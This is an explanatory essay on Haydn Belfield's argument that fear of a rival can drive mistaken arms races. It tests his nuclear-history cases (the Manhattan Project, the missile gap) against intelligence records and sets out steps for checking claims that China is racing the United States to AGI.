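# Haydn Belfield's "Are you really in a race?" and how to check a claim of an AI arms race

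## What Belfield argued, and to whom

*Are you really in a race?* is an essay that Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022. It is about how clever and well-meaning people come to back an arms race against a rival who is not racing. Belfield was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, but he took his evidence from two episodes in nuclear history. One was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The other was the "missile gap", the false belief in the United States from 1957 to 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In both, he wrote, American experts committed themselves to an emergency weapons programme to keep up with an enemy that had decided against one of its own.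 He feared that people who work on the dangers of AI would one day do the same, most probably out of fear of China.

Belfield had spent five years at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Before that he had been a parliamentary researcher for a Labour MP in the Shadow Cabinet, and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of his publications dealt with AI and security, according to the Cambridge centre's profile, *Haydn Belfield*, and he had advised the British, American and Singaporean governments. He was also writing a doctoral thesis on what the mixed record of nuclear, biological and cyber arms control can teach those who want to govern AI internationally, according to the University of Oxford's page *Haydn Belfield*.

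Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. The forum is its main discussion board. By 2022 many members thought advanced AI might endanger humanity's survival, and some worked on the problem full time, in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) or in governance (the laws, agreements and institutions around AI). Belfield was writing for these people and for those who build AI. In a reply under the post he said he had perhaps been thinking especially of "a machine learning researcher who doesn't know much about history". So he told two memorable stories, relying on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and later became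 a famous whistleblower.

### The argument, step by step

The reasoning in *Are you really in a race?* has five steps.

1. Able, well-meaning people believed that they were racing an expansionist, totalitarian rival. Physicists such as Leo Szilárd feared a German atomic bomb; analysts such as Ellsberg feared a Soviet missile force that could destroy most American bombers on the ground.
2. Because they believed this, they argued for a crash programme and then worked on it.
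3. The rival was not running one. Germany decided against a crash programme for the bomb in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a large missile build-up in 1958.
4. The main effect of the American effort was therefore to bring dangerous weapons forward in time, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and around five years for the missiles.
5. People worried about AI could make the same mistake over AGI, and hasten a technology that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

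The fourth step depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Belfield thought it reasonable to assume that the United States would not have launched either programme without experts to press for it and staff it. One commenter asked how anyone could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield replied that not building a bomb was the default. The other major powers had considered the cost and the years it would take and had declined, so it was the American decision that needed explaining. He also speculated that haste had affected how the weapons arrived as well as when, since the missiles were introduced quickly and fearfully at a tense moment of the Cold War.

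### Sprints, mistaken races and gaps

Belfield calls a crash programme with very large funding a "sprint", and his yardstick is spending of about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the peak year. The figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), written for members of Congress who wanted to know what a similar push on energy would take. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years and the Apollo moon programme cost $98 billion over fourteen, but each cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. Spending on federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s never exceeded 0.1%.

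Scale matters to the argument because it separates a sprint from ordinary rivalry. A commenter asked Belfield whether the United States and Germany had in fact been in a nuclear race until 1942. He replied that they had to some extent, but that the level of funding was crucial, and President Roosevelt approved serious funding only in October 1941. In this usage, two countries can compete hard, pay for large laboratories and talk constantly about winning without either sprinting.

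A mistaken race is a sprint that a country begins or continues because it wrongly believes a rival is sprinting. Belfield treated such races as one form of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. The political scientist Steve Saideman explains the dilemma in *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each looks after itself. When one state adds a military capability for its own safety, its neighbours worry about how it might use that capability and build up in turn, and the first state may end up less secure than before. How far this applies depends on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for greedy states is deterrence, but when dealing with insecure states, policymakers have to take the security dilemma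 into account.

In a security dilemma, two states can count each other's missiles correctly and still frighten each other into building more. A mistaken race, by contrast, rests on a factual error, because the sprint that people fear does not exist. This is why Belfield put so much weight on information. He thought accurate knowledge of German plans in 1942, or of Soviet plans in 1957, could have prevented a dangerous escalation.

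Belfield called the future version the "AGI gap", after the missile gap. People perceive one when they think an opponent has a "non-negligible" chance, which he put at more than 10%, of reaching AGI first. That threshold is low enough that someone who gives the rival a 15% chance, and so expects it to lose, still perceives an AGI gap. Believers in the missile gap, by contrast, thought the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. Belfield offered the 10% as the level of fear at which he expected people to start calling for a sprint, not as the level that would justify one. He reused the 0.4% figure for the sprint, which he calculated as about $84 billion a year. That sum is based on a $21 trillion economy and would rise as the economy grows.

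### Why people who fear AI might speed it up

Belfield was addressing people who had spent years warning against AI races, and he asked why they would call for one. He answered with the two nuclear cases. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Ellsberg wrote an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy. Both later worked on American weapons programmes because they believed that a worse regime was about to get there first.

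Belfield expected the same fear to influence AI researchers "in the next few decades". They would become convinced that they faced an opponent who was careless about safety and likely to misuse AGI, and would write something equivalent to the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent Roosevelt in 1939, or to the Gaither Report, which warned the US government of a missile gap in November 1957. He thought the most likely form was a project by the United States, perhaps with close allies, started out of fear of a Chinese project. He already saw conditions that could lead to such a project. Some in the AI risk community pointed out that China had few alignment researchers and that authoritarian control of AI would be undesirable, neither of which he denied. In Washington, politicians such as Senator Tom Cotton were already talking of an AI arms race.

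One reader pointed out that the argument needs fewer assumptions than Belfield had made. This reader wrote that most people who study AI risk fear misuse less than accidents, in which somebody deploys a system without realising that it is out of control. Anyone with that fear can feel trapped in a race with any opponent, however decent. Another reader applied the warning to companies, saying that they should not excuse their own rush towards AGI by assuming that others are closer to it, and Belfield agreed.

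Belfield drew three lessons. People should be highly confident that a rival sprint is under way before they argue for a sprint or join one. They should be careful when others insist on secrecy, because it can sustain belief in a false gap and shut out those who doubt it. Scientists should not easily give up the power they have, since a sprint depends on them both to argue for it and to do the work.

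### What he did not claim

Several readers took *Are you really in a race?* for a general theory of arms races, and Belfield explained its limits in the replies. A commenter, Stefan, objected that both main cases pointed the same way, while examples on the other side were mentioned briefly and had no effect on the conclusions. One such example was that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, which was far too long. Belfield conceded nearly all of the objection. He wrote that the post "would quite clearly be inadequate" as an argument for an overall pattern, because it did not define the full set of cases or show that these two were typical of it. He also accepted that a critic could fairly say he had picked the cases by their outcome, and that he had relied mainly on quotations from two books. He wanted to give readers an example to keep in mind,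 so that when someone called for a sprint they would stop and ask whether they were "in an Ellsberg situation". He had not tried to show that mistaken sprints are more common than failures to sprint in time, though he hoped somebody would study the question.

Belfield did not say that all sprints are wrong. The post says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to join a project meant to deter a Nazi bomb, meaning that the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time. A commenter named Christian replied that the criticism relied partly on hindsight, and that the physicists had to weigh the possibility of a murderous regime with a nuclear monopoly. Belfield agreed, and extended the point to the missile experts of 1957 to 1959. He was still struck that the better information that came in 1944 and 1961 did not stop either build-up. He also advised people to be careful about secrecy,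 not to give it up entirely, which was a milder position than some readers supposed.

### A more guarded version, and a prize

In July 2022 Belfield and Christian Ruhl made the case to a different audience in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project veterans. Ruhl had worked on global order at Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. He was very probably the Christian in the comment thread, because that commenter had recommended both of the scholars the article draws on for its new material.

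The first is Glaser, who asks in an older paper, *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require a build-up, arming is the right policy, even after accounting for the risk of provoking a war. If the decision is "poorly matched to its security environment", the build-up is suboptimal and makes the state less safe. This test is separate from the forum post's, which covered only whether the rival was sprinting. A government may be right that its rival is sprinting and still respond in a way that leaves it worse off, or be wrong about the rival and still acquire weapons that its situation required.

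The other addition concerns AI itself. Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, had argued that a country may gain by merely acting as if it had advanced AI. Her essay, written in about 2020, appeared in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, a collection on AI and international security that Ruhl helped to introduce. Warships visiting foreign ports are visible proof of a navy, but a software demonstration proves much less, because an observer cannot easily tell whether the machine or people behind the scenes did the work. Cummings gave the example of companies whose calendar-scheduling chatbots were really human employees. Rivals who are fooled may then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. Her low opinion of what AI could do now looks mistaken, but the difficulty of checking a rival's claims does not depend on it.

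The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is more cautious in tone than the forum post. In it, Belfield and Ruhl wrote that some sprints are not mistaken, and that some mistaken sprints are neither suboptimal nor dangerous. The forum post described the physicists as "arguably right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew of the German programme, while the article described them as "surely right". Belfield and Ruhl also called China and Russia "very real threats". They dismissed some of Washington's warnings about an "AI gap" as frothy, arguing that in 2022 the United States and its allies still dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact research and talent. But they told American experts not to be complacent about that lead, and asked for vigorous intelligence-gathering and sober assessment of the results.

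The forum post was also entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, whose results came out on 1 October 2022. It won a $5,000 second prize, awarded to runners-up. Three other authors won the top prizes of $20,000 or $25,000. Of the 341 entries, 31 shared $120,000. The judges found the story compelling and thought many people would do well to take its point more to heart. They especially liked that Belfield had described in concrete terms a process that could plausibly end in catastrophe, and had based it on a relevant piece of history. But they found his suggestions for the effective altruism community vague, and could not tell how much of his implied advice its members already accepted. Belfield had acknowledged in the post that the AI risk community generally agreed on the importance of making sure that a race is real, and wrote that he was underlining the point.

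## What happened in the two nuclear cases, and what they can show

### The bomb

Szilárd had good reason to fear a German bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and nothing suggested that they would fall behind in using the discovery. The letter that he and Einstein sent Roosevelt in August 1939 asked for a go-between with the physicists, a supply of uranium, and money to speed up experiments in university laboratories. This was much less than a Manhattan Project, which *Are you really in a race?* says the letter called for.

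Little came of the Einstein letter for two years. By Belfield's own account, that changed in 1941, when the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant travelled from Britain, won over American colleagues and promised that the British would share all their research. That research was the MAUD report, in which a committee of scientists in Britain had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved the American programme on 9 October 1941. So scientists did bring about the sprint, as Belfield argues, but the Einstein letter, whose "tragedy" he put in one of his subtitles, was not enough. Fear of Germany had existed since 1939, but the technical argument that a bomb would work was new in 1941.

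In June 1942, eight months after Roosevelt's decision, Germany decided not to pursue a bomb. Belfield gives three reasons, and the first two would have been enough without the third. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the raw materials and the workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German programme, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

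The order of these dates suggests that the Americans' mistake was continuing their project, not starting it. Germany was not sprinting in October 1941, but it had not ruled a sprint out either, so there was no decision for a spy to report. Better information could have corrected the Americans only from the middle of 1942, when their own project was already under way. One commenter under the post also said the tragic part was carrying on after the Germans had stopped.

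The information did arrive, but late. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence on the German programme succeeded because General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept the whole effort under his own authority. By the autumn of 1944 at least one physicist at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat, had learned that there was no German bomb to deter. He resigned, but the project continued.

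Belfield's estimate that the sprint brought the bomb forward "by perhaps a decade" is the weakest part of this case. He argues that spending 0.4% of GDP would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up by 1949 only through espionage. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how long the delay would have been. The powers that declined to build a bomb during the war did so mainly because it would arrive too late and take resources from the fighting. Those objections no longer applied once the war ended in 1945, and rivalry with the Soviet Union was by then a new reason to build one. The length of the delay matters to Belfield because he hopes that international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953. A five-year delay would have moved the bomb only to 1950.

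Belfield also reports that Einstein called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life. The usual source is the chemist Linus Pauling, who noted the remark after a conversation with Einstein in 1954. According to Pauling's note, Einstein added that there had been some justification, the danger that the Germans would make a bomb. This qualified regret is close to Belfield's view that the physicists' choice was defensible given what they knew.

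### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) recounts that the Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket some weeks later to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, a secret group appointed by the White House produced the Gaither Report. During the final SALT II arms treaty negotiations, a former special assistant to President Eisenhower recalled in The New York Review of Books that the group had expected as many as 150 Soviet ICBMs aimed at the United States by 1959. By the same account, the Soviet Union had at most half a dozen at the end of 1960, and those were almost unserviceable.

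The forecasts rested on very little evidence. In 1960 the intelligence agencies admitted, in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that they had no direct evidence of how fast Soviet factories were producing the missiles. Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that they were coming out "like sausages". The agencies drew very different numbers from the same limited evidence, and their argument can be followed in three documents. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records what each agency had forecast the year before. The other two are National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American agencies: CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), from June, and CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from September.

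| Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961, according to | Forecast made in 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (from June, the majority view) | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | no more than a few | with the majority |
| State Department | – | 75–125 | with the majority |

Belfield dates the discovery of the error to 7 June 1961, which is more than three months too early. In the June estimate the agencies still credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers, though they could not confirm any launching sites beyond the test range. They wrote that they could not be sure whether Soviet secrecy had hidden the sites or few existed. The majority based its figure partly on a "sense of the tempo" of the programme and partly on an allowance for what its intelligence coverage had probably missed. The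 Air Force reasoned from Soviet aims, holding that Soviet leaders needed clear military superiority to eliminate the United States as a rival, and forecast about 1,450 launchers by 1966. The State Department's intelligence director complained that the estimate gave no maximum, and offered 200 as the highest number consistent with the evidence. The Army and Navy, which thought the evidence for sites in the field was weak, came closest to the truth.

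The correction came in the second estimate, dated 21 September in the State Department's *September 1961* document list. In it, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision". They had at last identified deployment sites, partly because the sites resembled the test range, and they now believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas of the country where sites were most likely.

Belfield takes his figure of "exactly four" missiles from Ellsberg. It doesn't appear in the published text of either estimate, but officials have withheld parts of both, so it may be in a deleted passage. The closest published passage describes the low end of the September range, where the analysts said the Soviet Union might be able to fire only a token salvo, from the test range and one operational site, "perhaps Plesetsk". Ellsberg placed his four missiles at Plesetsk. He may have been remembering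 what the agencies had seen, while their published range also allowed for sites they had missed. Belfield's main point still holds, because the United States had about forty operational ICBMs by then, and the agencies judged that the Soviet force posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces, although it could still destroy a number of cities.

His claim that the Soviet Union decided against a missile build-up in 1958 needs more qualification. In the September estimate, the agencies inferred that Soviet leaders had chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to press ahead with a smaller successor. The agencies still believed the leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They also counted about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries. The Soviet Union had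 postponed its ICBM build-up, and anyone who concluded in 1961 that it did not want one would have made the opposite mistake to Gaither's.

Belfield is largely right about secrecy, once the dates are corrected. The June estimate was Top Secret. CIA's annex on the evidence, whose title he cites, also contained codeword material, which only people with a further clearance could read, and the September estimate carried a codeword too. The agencies planned to summarize the new finding briefly in a more general estimate due that December. But Belfield also writes that officials sidelined the Army and Navy dissenters during the 1950s. By 1961 at least, that is true only in the sense that the dissenters' view did not prevail. The June estimate, which went to the White House, included their dissents in footnotes and in a separate section.

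In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech to let the Soviet government know that the US government no longer believed in the missile gap. Belfield thinks that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and that the Soviet Union responded with two nuclear tests, including the largest ever. The speech is unlikely to have prompted the largest test, which Khrushchev had announced four days earlier.

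The American build-up continued regardless. Gresham, in a popular history of the episode, mentions a figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles from the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs; the United States eventually built about a tenth of that. Belfield concludes that a sprint is harder to stop than to avoid. But the continued build-up can also count against him, because if belief in the gap had been driving it, the end of that belief should have slowed it. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, describe two classified studies, finished in 1973 and 1981. Both found that American and Soviet forces responded to each other slowly and loosely, and that budgets, technology and each side's own habits accounted for much of what each side built. The three are arguing for a larger American arsenal, so they have a reason to like this result, but it does fit what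 happened after September 1961.

Belfield estimates that the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. But the Atlas, the first American ICBM, had top priority in the Air Force from 1954 and in the country from 1955, well before anyone spoke of a missile gap. Belfield's own timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success, and a successful one in November 1958. A scare that began in late 1957 cannot have advanced the missile's development by anything like five years. It could have made the United States deploy more missiles, and sooner, but the five-year figure for that is a guess. Belfield takes it from the date when the Soviet build-up began, which assumes that without the scare the Americans would have waited until then.

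### Other cases, on both sides

Belfield mentions two further mistaken races. The first is the bomber gap of the mid-1950s, which the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces to a Soviet air display in 1955. Ten M-4 heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand, then returned in a different formation. Western observers counted at least twenty and estimated from normal serviceability rates that the Soviets might have forty, though apparently only the ten existed. American analysts overstated Soviet production until the end of 1957. By 1958, better methods and the first photographs from U-2 spy planes had brought their estimates close to the true figures.

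The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 M-4s, as Belfield says, but he leaves out the Tu-95, a better aircraft. The Soviets kept about 100 of those in service throughout the Cold War. He also treats the American fleet of more than 2,500 bombers as a response to the scare, though the B-47, the first American all-jet medium bomber, had entered service in 1953. The United States did overestimate the Soviet bomber force, but that error probably explains only part of the American fleet.

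In the second case, the Soviet Union was mistaken. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders believed that the United States was ahead in biology and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Partly for that reason, they broke the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in November 1969 and had the weapons destroyed. If Belfield is right, a truthful public statement by the United States was not enough to dispel the Soviet fear. A commenter suggested a parallel in Japan, whose leaders supposedly started a biological programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the danger of such weapons and the need to ban them.

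Rivals have also sometimes moved faster than expected. At the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in 1953, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Groves said it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, writes that some in Britain before 1914 dismissed alarm about German shipbuilding as scaremongering. Britain scaled back its own programme, and Germany increased its warship building.

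The Soviet missile force itself is the most awkward counter-example. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American agencies had persistently underestimated it. He had been one of the alarmists of the 1950s, and Belfield lists him among the brilliant people whom the missile gap misled into the opposite error. The former Eisenhower aide in The New York Review of Books rejected Wohlstetter's general claim and described two decades of exaggeration, including false alarms about Soviet missile defences. But even the aide conceded that American intelligence had for several years significantly underestimated the Soviet ICBM build-up of the late 1960s.

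The government's own records support Wohlstetter on that decade. In CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964), the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have "some hundreds" of ICBM launchers by the end of the 1960s and not to try to match the United States. They counted 1,527 in October 1972, as reported in CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the undercount of launchers in the 1960s was about as large as the overcount in the 1950s, though the undercount was a much smaller share of a much larger force. The error changed direction again in the 1970s. Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

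### How often the fear is wrong

This record strengthens Stefan's complaint about the choice of cases. Belfield chose his two because the fear had proved false, so they cannot show how often such fears prove false. Estimating that would also require collecting race claims that turned out to be true and sprints that nobody noticed until they were well advanced. Two cases are enough for the cautionary tale that Belfield said he intended. The missile gap is the better one, because the Soviet crash deployment that Americans feared was absent from the start.

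He did think that paranoia, aversion to risk, and the interest of armed services and their suppliers in a frightening enemy were reasons to expect exaggeration. He suggested testing the idea on the United States during and after the Second World War. CIA's *Watching the Bear* supports part of it. Analysts sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary. They hardly ever considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to what the United States did, in which case the extra preparation could itself provoke a response. Yet much the same institutions later undercounted Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s, so this habit cannot have been decisive.

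A single case can't show whether someone judged the odds well. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, explains that the solution is to score many judgements together and check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

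Nobody seems to have done this for sprints. The nearest work is on the spread of nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes how the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* lists, country by country, how many testable assessments there were and what share proved correct. A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, reports that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. The exaggerated reports of Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a major exception.

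That ratio is evidence against the view that fears of a rival are usually inflated. But it only covers mistakes about how far a programme has got, and American agencies have also tended to overestimate how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield asks whether a rival has begun a crash programme at all, which is partly a question of progress and partly of intentions.

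## How to check a claim that a rival is racing

A race claim is a statement that a named rival is sprinting towards a named capability, offered as a reason to speed up. Nobody knows how often such claims turn out to be wrong, so each one has to be judged on its own evidence. Belfield listed some kinds of evidence worth collecting, but he did not say what order to work in or what would count as an answer. A policy worker who wants to check whether a race is real could take five steps. The third step and the warning about secrecy in the fourth are Belfield's, and the rest is added here to fill the gaps he left.

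1. Write the claim down: who is racing, towards what, where the finish line is and what the winner gets.
2. Separate how close the rival is, what it intends and how much it spends.
3. Gather evidence on each, and note what each kind of evidence can miss.
4. Ask who is making the claim, what they gain from it and whether outsiders can see the evidence.
5. Decide in advance what would change your mind, and set a date to check again.

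Belfield expected the feared rival to be China, so the natural claim to check is that China is racing the United States to AGI.

### Writing the claim down

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the commission's case the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He noticed that the commission had defined AGI, in a single sentence, both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Those two levels could be reached years apart, so a government could not tell from the definition when its programme had succeeded.

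What the winner would gain is often just as vague. Analysts at Rhodium Group, a research firm, write that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, replying to Lovely, asked what the United States would do with AGI in the year or so before China caught up. Gwern thought nobody had a serious plan, after considering mass hacking of Chinese AI programmes, air strikes, licensing the technology to Beijing and simply enjoying the growth.

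The answer determines how much a lead is worth. Armed forces take years to absorb AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, so a lead of a few months has little military value. If AI can soon improve itself quickly, the same few months could be decisive. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued that many decisions about chip exports also depend on whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is imminent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* takes up their point.

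A claim that a rival is racing is harder to state for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. In 1942 the question was whether one government was building one kind of weapon, in factories with hardly any other use. Private companies lead the work on AI, so a claim about "China" might refer to the Party leadership or to the founder of a start-up. A data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve customers the next, so building one is weak evidence of its owner's aims.

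AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Spies saved Soviet physicists time, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues that American AI security cannot stay as it is, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. If that is right, China could reach AGI soon after the United States without sprinting, and an American sprint would help it get there sooner.

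A testable version of the claim might therefore be that by December 2026 the Chinese government will have started a crash programme, or pushed companies into one, to build AGI before any American company does.

### Closeness, intentions and spending

A country can stay close to its rival by copying, want AGI without paying for it, or spend heavily on AI for its factories. People who disagree about China are often answering different questions. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) addresses closeness, arguing that those who expect China to win if America slows down have misread China's capabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, addressed intentions when he told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*).

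Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a different kind of argument in a January 2025 essay on export controls and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, about what would follow if China caught up. He wrote that even if US and Chinese AI were equally capable, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding global lead. This argument could be correct, and a good reason to restrict chip sales, even if China has no crash programme.

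In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI development because "we're leading China by a lot", as reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The commission, by contrast, had wanted to hurry because China was racing. Anyone who hears either argument should ask the speaker what they could learn about China that would make them slow down.

### The evidence in late 2026

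Belfield's indicators all have blind spots, and some can also raise false alarms.

| Indicator | Possible sign of a sprint | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Leading people stop publishing | Firms also keep quiet for commercial reasons; nobody may be tracking new recruits |
| Computing power | One programme gathers most of the best chips | Rented or smuggled chips, copied models, more efficient methods |
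| State spending | A budget approaching 0.4% of GDP | Private money, and subsidies that serve several purposes |
| Spies and informants | Orders from the top leadership | Sources may know only a part, or repeat boasts |
| Open sources | Plans, purchases, released models | Propaganda, and whatever labs and governments hold back |

Closeness is the easiest of the three to measure. The China analyst Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November 2026, put the leading American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the upper end of the gap. Earlier in the year, The Cipher Brief had reported a gap of three to six months for open Chinese models, and about seven months on a broader estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The evidence for these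 estimates is better than it was for the missile estimates, because Chinese labs publish many of their models and anyone can test them. A lab may still keep its best model private, and then the gap between released models differs from the gap between labs.

The danger from a rival's AI can grow even if the rival stays equally far behind. In *Red Lines*, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and urged readers to judge them by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* worried that even a steady lag of six to nine months becomes a concern once models pass certain thresholds. Both points are good reasons to improve defences,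 but they don't help establish whether China is sprinting.

Wang says the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China and that the gap is widening. That count leaves out some of what Chinese labs can do by renting and smuggling chips and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CNAS (2026) describes unauthorised distillation of American models as a way round the shortage. China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. This would help a sprint, but it would also help the rest of the economy, so an observer cannot infer from it which purpose Beijing has in mind.

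Beijing's policy on chips is better evidence of its intentions than the totals are. Wang reports that Beijing restricts its own labs' use of Nvidia chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones, which he expects to remain uncompetitive for at least a decade. A government that thought it was in a desperate race to AGI would be unlikely to do that, though it might if it were preparing for a contest it expected to last twenty years.

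Spending is much harder to check. Belfield's benchmark of 0.4% of GDP now comes to roughly $120 billion a year for the United States and nearly $80 billion for China, but China has no public AGI budget to compare with that. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project. They described public support for computing power and data that would reach small firms as well as large ones. Such support could help a sprint to AGI or ordinary adoption of AI, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

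In the same article, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the leading AI companies, most of them American, as investing hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI. They do not say over what period, and some of the money goes to serving customers. But if most of it is spent within a year or two, American private spending alone has already passed the yardstick. A Chinese official who ran this check on the United States would find more reason for alarm than an American official would find in China. Chinese military experts, at least, were already alarmed in 2024. Sam Bresnick, who studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Lawfare podcast that people in China worried that they were behind and that the gap might be widening.

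Silence among researchers can be a sign of a secret sprint. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and inferred that the Americans were building a bomb. China's best-known AI researchers still speak publicly. On 10 January 2026 the founder of the AI company Zhipu, the chief executive of its competitor Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covered the published transcript. A secret programme could still exist, but it would have to do without many of the country's best-known researchers.

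### Does China want AGI?

China's plans suggest that it wants widespread use of AI and has no special programme for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that top leaders had not made it a national target. The government was promoting adoption through its AI+ Initiative to move the economy away from low-cost exports. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di likewise contrasts this practical approach with speculative attempts at a breakthrough. Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because they lack chips and partly because of what Beijing wants. The physicist Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk, reached a similar view after meeting investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. According to Gwern, Hsu found no Chinese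 Manhattan Project, but did find quiet confidence that China could catch up a few years later.

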